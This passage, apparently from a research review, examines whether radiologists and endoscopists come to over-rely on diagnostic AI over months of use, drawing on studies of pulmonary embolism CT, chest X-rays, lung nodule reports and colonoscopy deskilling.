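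*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, found automation neglect in both its own results and the radiologist data. Neither result comes from ordinary clinical work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that Agarwal's experiment took place in a controlled setting, whereas they studied AI in live use.

Averages also hide large differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the same project. When they judged whether a chest X-ray was abnormal at all, AI help increased one radiologist's average error by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale and reduced another's by 5.6. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. This weakens the idea that experience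 explains the difference between the Munich and British studies, at least for chest X-rays.

Yu and colleagues also warn of a false pattern that a department could easily find in its own figures. If it measures radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from AI on the same films, the weakest readers will seem to gain most. Their unaided scores were poor partly by chance, so they would tend to score better on a second reading even without AI. The pattern almost disappeared when the researchers used separate films for the two measurements.

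### How reliance can be too low and too high

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of cases. Taib and Dratsch and their colleagues looked at cases the AI got wrong, where any reader who gives the AI some weight will do worse, even one who follows Bayes' rule exactly. For example, the AI might miss an abnormal film that a radiologist, reading alone, thinks is 40% likely to be abnormal. If her cut-off is 30%, she would have reported it on her own. With the weights measured in Agarwal's experiment, the absence of a flag lowers her estimate to 28%, and she calls the film normal. Her reading then fails to correct the AI's error, even though she gave the AI much less weight than Bayes' rule would.

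A fall in a radiologist's accuracy on films the AI got wrong proves that the AI influenced the readings. To prove over-reliance, a researcher must also count what the radiologist gained on films the AI got right. In Matsumoto's pilot, the radiologist who lost 6 of the 12 unmarked nodules found 95 of the 96 correctly marked ones, up from 79. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice and how much the hospital relies on the radiologist to catch its errors.

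The same radiologist can also err in both directions. She may pay too little attention to a flag on a film where she saw nothing, which is where a flag is most informative, and too much to a flag on a shadow she had already noticed. Some people also follow AI more than others do, so an average weight of 0.26 is compatible with a few radiologists copying nearly everything.

The experimental set-up probably matters too. Agarwal's radiologists first studied the AI's published performance and 50 example films with its output. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, then a run of errors they had no reason to expect. Radiologists in a department that has used a reliable program for a year may be more like Dratsch's.

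### What could increase deference over months

The experiments above lasted a few sessions at most, so they cannot show whether radiologists give the AI more or less weight as they keep using it. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI estimate shown in one session no longer affected readings of the same film at least two weeks later. This rules out a lasting memory of individual AI results, but it does not test whether a radiologist's way of reading changes after thousands of films. Researchers have done long-term studies of only a few possible causes of such a change.

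**Justified trust.** A radiologist who starts with automation neglect has good reason to give the AI more weight as she learns how accurate it is. If her weight on the AI rises from 0.26 toward 1, she will agree with it more often and be right more often, at least if she also allows for the overlap with her own evidence. The drop in rejected flags that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found in live use is consistent with both this explanation and automation bias. A radiologist can also keep trusting an AI after it has become less accurate. Hall quotes an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good AI may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

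Radiologists can mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation. When a radiologist and the AI both call a film normal, a shared miss looks the same at the time as a correct reading, and the radiologist seldom learns later which it was. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 Thai radiologists who had each used chest X-ray AI every day for about four years. One said that if the AI flags the area she was already concerned about, "then we're done".

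This effect could reinforce itself. When the invented department's radiologist copies the AI on half of the films, her agreement with it rises from 84.8% to 92.4%. If she judges the AI by how often they agree, it now seems much more accurate, although only her own behaviour has changed, and she has a new reason to copy it. No one appears to have tested this loop over months of chest X-ray reading, but laboratory evidence suggests that information about errors affects how people search. As its title states, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that even false feedback reduced the tendency to miss rare targets.

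**Search habits.** That tendency matters for triage because abnormal films are rare among the unflagged ones, about one in 82 in the invented department. A radiologist who reads hundreds of unflagged films and finds almost nothing may start to end each search sooner. If this becomes a habit, it could persist on films whose AI output is hidden, and would then count as carry-over. The eye-tracking studies show changes in gaze while the AI output is on the screen, but they were too short to show a habit, and Taib's readers had little earlier experience with AI.

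A radiologist who lets the AI find nodules gets less practice at finding them herself. If her unaided skill declines enough, the AI's flag will become stronger evidence than her own reading. In the invented department, her "abnormal" call has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% sensitivity divided by a 5% false-positive rate), which makes it stronger evidence than a flag. If her sensitivity falls to 70% and her specificity to 90%, the ratio drops to 7, and the flag becomes the stronger evidence. It would then be sensible for her to defer to the AI, even though deferring caused her skill to decline. Researchers have looked for a loss of unaided skill after months of AI use in other areas of medicine, but apparently not in chest X-ray reading.

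If AI saves time and managers respond by adding films to the list, radiologists will have less time to check the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as advice became harder to verify. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time for a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. In the Munich study, three of the five radiologists saved between 6 and 17 seconds per case. The pressure may be small for chest films alone, because the Thai radiologists read only about 31 a day, and saving 6 to 17 seconds on each would free between three and nine minutes. AI doesn't always save time. Agarwal's radiologists were 4% slower with it, and Taib's took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, against 25 seconds on those with none. The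 link from workload to growing deference is plausible, but these studies did not test it over time.

**Fear of liability.** One Thai radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it. This fear makes most sense for flags, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag leaves a record of having been warned, while one who accepts a false flag usually only causes an extra scan. If this fear drives the drift, radiologists' agreement with the AI should rise more over the months when it flags an X-ray than when it doesn't.

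Agarwal and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own estimate and the AI's. This version did not fit the data, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But they were reading old cases and could not be sued over them, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists respond to AI in the clinic.

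Concern about lawsuits could also discourage radiologists from copying the AI's flags. In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, about 75% found that a radiologist who had read the film once had breached the duty of care, compared with about 53% for a radiologist who had read it twice. Knowing this result would give a radiologist a reason to look at the film again before signing the report. Because the experiment studied jurors, we can only guess whether radiologists would change their habits in response, over months or at all.

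### What could reduce it

Frequent false alarms may lead radiologists to ignore flags, and half the flags in the invented department are false. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of computer advice "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. Madhavan and Wiegmann, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, reported that people penalised machine experts more than human ones for the same error rate. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed ten AI experts as well as the radiologists, and most interviewees thought that too little trust was more common in practice than too much.

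More hopefully, radiologists may learn where the AI fails. Several of the Thai radiologists said they read the film and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI output, then go back to the film. They said they had learned through use which findings the AI often gets wrong, and now check those more carefully. Radiologists who work like this would resemble the workshop-trained readers in He and colleagues' experiment, whose extra agreement with the AI was with its correct answers.

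The interviews are weak evidence that this happens over years of use. The researchers chose radiologists for their experience with AI and recorded what they said about their work, but did not observe any readings. Radiologists who have come to defer to the AI may not be aware of it.

Radiologists can also learn only so much from the errors they notice. The Thai participants' examples of mistakes included nipple shadows, ECG leads and bone that the AI had taken for disease, all of which a radiologist can recognise immediately. At 31 films a day, a radiologist in the invented department would see nearly three false flags daily. The AI would miss an abnormal film only about once every three days, and she would learn of the miss only if she found the abnormality herself or the patient came back. If she also searches unflagged films less carefully, she will notice fewer of these misses and may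 conclude that the AI has improved. Months of use could therefore make radiologists better at dismissing false flags but no better at finding abnormalities the AI misses. Taib's readers, who were mostly new to AI, already did better on the false flags and worse on the missed cancers.

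## Evidence that agreement with AI changes during use

The longest record of radiologists working with an AI comes from CT scans of the lungs, not from chest X-rays. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a large American health system that introduced a program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Their data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, and include the AI's result for 53,880 of the scans. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% or 13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI did not flag, and this share hardly changed over the five years.

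The radiologists did not read these scans independently of the AI program, which moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and put a bright orange alert in the reading software, with a preview of the suspicious image and a heat map. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so the AI worked more as a second opinion during the reading than as triage. She probably had more chance to form her own view before seeing the flag than a radiologist whose chest X-ray list the AI has already sorted.

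### How individual radiologists changed

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also ranked the radiologists each year by the share of flags they rejected. The median radiologist rejected about 20% at first and none by the end. Near the top of the ranking, at the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then returned to judging for themselves.

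The rebound may not mean that any radiologist changed her habits. The ranking starts over each year, so the radiologist at the 95th percentile in year five may not be the one from year two. The 44 radiologists with the lowest volumes, a quarter of the total, read only 300 scans between them, which at the average flag rate comes to fewer than one flag each. A radiologist who sees two flags in a year can only have a rejection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so a few more occasional readers could raise the 95th percentile to 50%.

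Unflagged scans matter more for safety. Among scans with an AI result, the AI did not flag about 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed. Radiologists' average rate of disagreement with the AI on unflagged scans barely changed, but the median and 75th-percentile rates fell steeply, and the highest rates fell and then partly recovered. Many radiologists may have come to diagnose fewer unflagged clots while a few diagnosed more, leaving the average steady, though small numbers make this ranking less reliable too.

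Radiologists still differed after five years, with some rejecting half their flags and others almost none. Agreement was highest among those who examined the AI's evidence moderately often. Radiologists who hovered over the preview image for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of flags, while the groups that did so for 8% and 45% of alerts each accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypasses the AI and the 45% group checks it more critically.

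### Learning, deference and other explanations

The researchers suggest three explanations for the fall in rejected flags: automation bias, learning from patients' outcomes, and institutional incentives to avoid missed clots and lawsuits.

To tell whether radiologists were learning or deferring, the researchers would need to know which flags were correct. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags could be judging every flag correctly if 88% of them are correct, but if only 75% are, she must be accepting at least 13 of every 25 false flags.

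Fear of lawsuits could explain why agreement rose on flagged scans but not, on average, on unflagged ones. But disagreement on unflagged scans started at 2% to 3% and had little room to fall, so learning and automation bias could produce the same contrast.

Repeat scans are only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first scan. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the AI's flag. The radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 65% of those scans and both found one on 31%. These percentages come from only about 26 patients, and doctors are more likely to repeat a scan when a patient gets worse or the first result was doubtful. A clot on the second scan may also be new. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, both found no clot on 54% of repeat scans, but treatment may have dissolved some of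 the original clots.

Rejections could also have fallen because different people were reading the scans. In the AI period, 187 radiologists signed scans, and they were active for an average of only 1.7 years. A change in the staff's mix of sexes or experience levels would not be enough to explain the fall. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, so even replacing every man with a woman would lower the rate by only about 6 points, compared with the actual fall of 18. Rejection rates across experience groups ranged only from 12.8% to 19.4%. But individual rates vary far more, and the average would fall quickly if a few busy radiologists who rejected half their flags left.

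The mix of sites also changed. The researchers count years from the first rollout in 2019, so a site that joined in November 2020 first appears in year two of the chart. If the average weights the sites equally and the three original sites had kept rejecting 30% of flags, the later sites would have had to accept almost every flag to bring the average down to 13%. New sites may have contributed to the fall but are unlikely to account for all of it.

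A change in patients seems a less likely cause of the fall in rejections. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% afterwards, but radiologists rejected nearly the same share of flags on emergency scans (15.9%) as on others (17.2%). Rejections also fell in the same way among emergency scans alone. However, the first year overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the kinds of patients within each department.

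Changes in the software are harder to rule out as an explanation. During the study, the vendor improved the interface and integrated it more closely with the queue and the image viewer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the core functions as consistent, but they report only one flag rate for the whole period. If the program began to raise fewer false flags, radiologists would have rejected fewer flags even if they were no more deferential than before.

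### A test using the diagnosis rate

If radiologists began accepting flags they would once have rejected, and nothing else changed, they should also have diagnosed more clots. The AI flagged 10.66% of scans, so an 18-point fall in the rejection rate would add about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans (0.18 × 10.66).

The reported rates show no such rise. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.11% of scans before the AI and 10.25% afterwards. The difference is 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.18, so the data are consistent with a rise of up to about half a point, but not with a rise of 1.9 points.

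The published figures combine all the AI years, which makes the comparison less decisive, because the 1.9-point rise should have come between the first of those years and the later ones. Radiologists rejected 16.3% of flags over the whole AI period, which implies that about a quarter of the flags came from the first year. The diagnosis rate could then have been 8.8% in the first year and 10.7% later, averaging 10.25%. If so, radiologists would have diagnosed fewer clots in the first AI year than before the AI was introduced, which would be odd unless the patients had changed.

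The monthly diagnosis rates are inconclusive. They range from 7% to 14% with no visible change, but with around 1,400 scans a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 0.8 points. A lasting step of 1.9 points would be much clearer in annual rates.

A change in the AI could explain both the fall in rejections and the flat diagnosis rate. The table compares two hypothetical scenarios, one in which only the radiologists change and one in which only the AI changes.

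| What changes | Period | Scans flagged | Flags rejected | Scans with an accepted flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists accept more flags | First year | 10.7% | 30% | 7.5% |
| | Later years | 10.7% | 12% | 9.4% |
| AI raises fewer false flags | First year | 12.7% | 30% | 8.9% |
| | Later years | 10.1% | 12% | 8.9% |

Both histories roughly fit the averages that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report for the AI period, but the radiologists change only in the first.

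More worryingly, radiologists may have come to follow the AI more closely on both flagged and unflagged scans. About 89% of scans had no flag, so if radiologists went from diagnosing a clot on 3% of these to 2%, which fits the study's 2% to 3% range, they would make 0.9 fewer diagnoses per 100 scans. That would cancel nearly half of the 1.9 they gained by accepting more flags, and the overall diagnosis rate would rise by only about one point.

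Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% afterwards, an increase that chance would not easily explain. The pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients could account for the rise, so it is not evidence that the AI did harm, but harm can't be ruled out.

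### Ten sessions with chest X-rays

Studies that test chest X-ray readers repeatedly have so far used old X-rays instead of live cases. Luis and colleagues tested a monitoring platform called FAMOS at two NHS trusts, with four readers at each. Each reader reviewed 180 X-rays over three months, in ten sessions of 18. Readers saw the AI output with the X-ray and accepted it only if they agreed with every finding. To reject it, they had to choose a reason from a list.

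Acceptance showed no trend at the first trust, where the readers were experienced reporting radiographers. The log-odds of acceptance (the logarithm of the ratio of accepted to rejected outputs) changed by −0.010 per session (P = .721). The log-odds rose by 0.074 per session (P = .020) at the second trust, where the readers were senior trainee radiologists.

The second trust's readers started at log-odds of 0.832, which means they accepted about 70% of the AI system's outputs. The log-odds rose by an estimated 0.074 per session, so after ten sessions they would reach 1.572, or about 83% acceptance. In a session of 18 films, a reader would then accept about two more outputs than at the start. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.012 to 0.137. From the same starting point, acceptance after ten sessions could be anywhere from 72% to 90% within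 that interval.

Of the four readers at this trust, one accepted the AI output increasingly often, another accepted it less often over time, and two showed no sustained trend. On control charts, which add up each reader's departures from the expected acceptance rate, no reader at either trust crossed the limit that would signal a real change. The regression has a separate starting level for each reader but the same slope for all of them, so the rise is probably less certain than its P value indicates.

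Working conditions may explain some of the difference between the trusts. The trainees fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. Rejecting an output took an extra step, so a busy reader could save time by accepting it. The researchers did not balance the sessions for difficulty, so the films in later sessions may also have been easier.

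The answers did not affect any patient's care, and the readers never recorded an impression of a film before seeing the AI output. The abstract describes the increase in agreement as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but without the correct readings, it could also be justified trust. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform and has a commercial interest in showing that hospitals need to monitor this kind of change. However, that interest would not explain why the study found no trend at one of its two sites.

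### Approving reports that the AI drafted

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave five radiologists complete AI drafts to edit instead of flags. A research program called KARA-CXR drafted findings for 756 publicly available chest X-rays, which the radiologists read in seven consecutive batches. They approved 54.6% of drafts without changes at the start and 60.2% by the end, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

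A larger share of normal films in the later batches is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point increase in the approval rate. The radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts for normal films and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so the share of normal films would have had to rise by about 34 points to produce that increase by itself. The later films could still have been easier in other ways, for example if their abnormalities were more obvious.

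The radiologists also got faster. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that average reading and reporting time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. Approving more drafts explains only a small part of this drop. Even if each additional approval had taken no time, 5.6 more approvals per 100 films would account for only 1.4 of the 6.5 seconds. The radiologists may have become more familiar with the software, or they may have checked the drafts less thoroughly, but the times alone are not enough to tell which.

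Hong and colleagues took the higher approval rate as a sign of growing confidence, but wrote, in a passage quoted by Radiology Business, that it "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy" of the final reports. The radiologists may simply have stopped making changes that did not matter, such as rewording a sentence. But a radiologist who approves a draft also accepts its omissions. If important omissions are rare, a test on 756 films may include too few to show whether radiologists have become worse at catching them.

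### Three years of nodule reports in Beijing

*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period of clinical work, using chest CT reports from Beijing Anzhen Hospital, which began using AI to find lung nodules in January 2019. A junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one corrects it, and both can see the AI output. The study compared the draft and corrected versions for randomly chosen patients. The table gives the results as percentages of all patients sampled in each period.

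| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report includes a nodule | 39.3% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| Senior adds a nodule the junior missed | 3.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Senior removes a nodule the junior reported | 1.4% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Senior changes the description of other lung lesions | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.4% |

The largest change came immediately after the AI's introduction, when the share of final reports with a nodule rose from 39% to 55%. Age does not explain the rise, because older patients tend to have more nodules and the share of patients aged 55 or over fell from 69% to 59% after the introduction. The AI probably led radiologists to report nodules that they would previously have missed or thought too small to mention. At a second hospital, Tsinghua Changgung, the share of final reports with a nodule rose from 46% to 53% after the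 AI's introduction in June 2021.

Over the next three years, the seniors added fewer nodules that the juniors had missed. The juniors may have missed fewer, either because the AI pointed them out or because they had learned from it. Or the seniors may have begun to search less carefully where the AI showed nothing. Liu and colleagues used the senior's report as the correct answer, so a scan counted as correctly read when the AI and both radiologists missed a nodule. The measured miss rate could fall even if the true rate rose. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may have influenced the seniors too.

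The seniors were still overruling the juniors in the second year, when they removed a nodule from 6.0% of reports, more than four times the rate before the AI. Many of these may have been false AI marks that the juniors had accepted, although the study did not compare the reports with the AI output. The rate then fell to 3.8% in the third year, perhaps because the juniors had become better at rejecting false marks or the seniors more willing to accept them. The hospital also switched to another company's AI system in 2021, the year the third sample began.

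The AI was mainly for nodules, so changes to the descriptions of other lung lesions serve as a comparison. These stayed at around 4%, which makes it less likely that the seniors had become stricter or more lenient about reports in general. The rise and fall in nodule corrections was probably related to the AI or to how the hospital reported nodules. However, the overall rate of nodule corrections showed no statistically significant trend over the three AI years (P = .21).

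### Live use on chest X-rays

Published reports of chest X-ray AI in daily use do not appear to track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI over months or years. The closest evidence is a survey of doctors at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, which has run Lunit INSIGHT CXR on every adult chest X-ray since March 2020. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey, conducted 16 months after the hospital began using the AI.

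The 13 radiologists who completed the survey said that they consulted the AI on 82.5% of chest X-rays on average. All 13 said they used it to reduce the risk of missing something, and six said that checking it had become routine. They rated how much they changed their own readings after seeing the AI result at an average of 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. These answers come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether the AI's influence was growing.

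A researcher could answer more of this question from the hospital's own records by comparing each radiologist's signed reports with the stored AI results, month by month. The hospital took about 6,850 adult chest X-rays a month, or some 116,000 between the AI's introduction and the survey, nearly as many as the CT scans in the twelve-year embolism study. The comparison would not show what the radiologists would have concluded without the AI, but it would show whether agreement in live chest X-ray reading followed the same trend as in the embolism study.

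Such an analysis would have to allow for a change of software. For the first year, the program checked for three kinds of finding. In March 2021, the hospital replaced it with a version that checked for nine. Suppose a radiologist agrees with the AI 97% of the time on each kind of finding, and that disagreements on different findings are independent. She would agree with its complete output on 91% of films with the old version (0.97³) and 76% with the new one (0.97⁹), even though she was reading exactly as before.

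## Evidence on unaided reading after long AI use

Radiologists in the embolism data agreed with the AI more over the years, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could only observe readings made with the AI running. Taking the AI away tests carry-over more directly. Output that a radiologist can't see doesn't influence her reading of that film, so if she now reads differently than she did before the AI arrived, something else has changed. Earlier work with the AI is one possible cause, but so are a heavier workload, different patients or the passing of two years. The test therefore needs comparable films and preferably a second group of radiologists who never had the AI.

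Even a clear fall in unaided detection would not prove drift toward the flags. If the hypothetical radiologist's unaided sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, she reports 50 fewer of the 1,000 abnormal films. Whether this indicates drift depends on which 50 films she now misses.

| Where the 50 lost films lie | Reports, of the 900 films the AI flags | Reports, of the 100 films the AI misses | Abnormal films on which she and the AI agree |
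|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 720 | 80 | 740 |
| Spread evenly | 675 | 75 | 700 |
| All among the AI's misses | 720 | 30 | 790 |
| All among the AI's flags | 670 | 80 | 690 |

A radiologist has moved toward the AI only if the abnormalities she has stopped catching are mainly ones the AI also misses. In the last row, she has instead stopped catching some that the AI finds for her. Her unaided readings agree with the AI less than before, and her catch rate is still 80%, so patients are at risk when the software is down rather than when it is wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to run the AI on the same films without showing her its flags and establish which films were truly abnormal. No long-term study appears to have done both.

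### Three readings of 980 chest CT scans

The closest study of radiologists used CT. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, used 980 chest CT scans that three senior general radiologists had reported before they ever used AI for chest CT. The radiologists then used a nodule-detection program routinely for about 26 months. When they stopped using it for the study, each reread the scans he or she had originally signed, without AI and from the images alone. They read the same scans again after three more months without AI.

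The original reports mentioned at least one nodule in 370 scans (37.8%). In the reread straight after AI use, the number fell to 260 (26.5%). Three months later it rose to 423 (43.2%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of reporting a nodule were about 40% lower in the first reread than in the original reports, and 25% higher in the last one. Most of the change came from scans on which the largest reported nodule measured 5 mm or less.

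An 11-point fall among senior radiologists is large, but nobody established which scans really contained a nodule. The radiologists may have missed nodules in the 110 scans that dropped out of the count, or they may have become less willing to report doubtful specks. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their results as changes in reporting, not in sensitivity or specificity. In the last reread, the radiologists reported a nodule in at least 53 scans whose original clinical reports mentioned none, so either the original reports left out real nodules or the radiologists were now reporting nodules that were not there.

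The original reports and the rereads were also made under different conditions. A radiologist who reports a scan for a patient usually knows why the doctor ordered it, may have an older scan to compare, and is responsible for the result. In the rereads she had only the images, and no patient depended on her answer. These differences could have lowered the number of nodules she reported even if she had never used AI, though knowing that researchers would examine her readings could have raised it.

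Comparing the two rereads avoids this problem, because both used images alone. The gap between them is even larger, at almost 17 points, but by the second reread the radiologists had seen the scans one more time. Three colleagues with no AI experience, rereading the same scans on the same schedule, would have shown how much rereading alone changes the count. Without them, the effect of 26 months of AI use cannot be separated from the effects of everything else that happened in that time. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were 980 scans, but only three radiologists read them, so one unusual reader could account for much of the pattern.

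If the first fall is real, the radiologists' readings probably moved away from the AI's output. At both Beijing hospitals that Liu and colleagues studied, the share of reports with a nodule rose when AI was introduced. If the program in Wu's study also marked many small nodules, radiologists whose readings had drifted toward its flags would have reported more of them when they read without it. They reported fewer, which fits the last row of the table above better than it fits drift toward the flags.

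### Skill, memory or effort

The radiologists might have recovered because they regained a skill, having had three months of unaided CT reading in which to practise finding small nodules. But regained skill should have brought them back to about 38%, and they reached 43%. Either something besides skill raised the final count, or the original clinical reports are a poor measure of what these radiologists could find in a study.

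Memory is a less likely explanation. Radiologists who remembered their previous answers would tend to repeat them, which would have kept the last count close to 26%. They also read an average of over 300 scans each per round. Memory could still have helped if a faint nodule is easier to notice on a scan the radiologist has already searched.

Greater effort would explain why the last count exceeded the original one. A radiologist who suspects that the study is testing whether she has lost skill will search harder and report smaller specks. The earlier fall could also have come from reduced effort among radiologists who were used to searching with a program's help.

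An experiment outside medicine shows that effort can drop before skill has time to decay. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help that the researchers later removed. On the last three questions, which everyone answered alone, the group that had lost the AI solved 76% and the control group solved 89%. The group that had lost the AI also skipped more questions. Reading skill doesn't decay over a few questions, so the difference must come mainly from how hard people tried or how they approached the task. Radiologists have professional reasons to persist that test participants lack, but the result makes a temporary dip after the AI's removal more believable than a loss of ability that recovers in three months.

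Wu and colleagues warn of a "potential vulnerability window" during AI downtime or a change of workflow. The window would be short if radiologists had only lapsed in effort, and a warning to staff might close it. If they had lost skill, patients would be at risk until the radiologists relearned it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the live video. The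 centres used it on some days and not others, and the researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years.

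The study was observational and used existing records, and the centres' work changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. With more patients, endoscopists may have spent less time on each, but the researchers had no data on bowel inspection time. The patients may also have differed between the periods. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of them in the earlier period and 40% in the later one, which limited how well the analysis could adjust for it. *Augmentation or erosion* also lists season and other trends over time as possible explanations.

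The results of AI-assisted colonoscopies are another reason to suspect a cause other than lost skill. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If it helped that much in Poland, unaided ability must have fallen sharply within weeks for the assisted rate to be lower than the earlier unaided rate. Fewer adenomas among the new patients, or more hurried examinations, would lower both the assisted and unaided rates without any loss of skill.

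Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may look better in trials than it is, because the endoscopists there have become worse at working without it. They can't tell from their own data whether this is true, since the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% in the same months is small enough to be due to chance.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good three months is followed by an ordinary three.

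Critics have made too much of the lack of a significant decline in adenomas or advanced adenomas per colonoscopy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), who summarise the published criticism in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is close to the 21% fall in the detection rate but measured with more statistical noise. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of almost half. The figures are much like what we would expect if endoscopists had mainly stopped noticing small growths.

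Exposure to the AI was also short. The study included 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist. This excludes screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, but the exposure was still small compared with the thousands of colonoscopies in a career. A change in attention seems more likely than the decay of a skill these doctors had practised for decades.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the AI get less practice at spotting polyps themselves and may attend more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is harmless only if they can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure those other parts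 of the job, so the idea remains untested. In a reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and said that better studies are needed to determine whether the effect is real.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since tested the question more directly and found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

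| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times those before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, though a fall from 28% to about 23% would still fit the Norwegian data. The inexperienced group did better with the AI. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, they found that almost none of that gain remained after the AI was removed (odds ratio 1.03).

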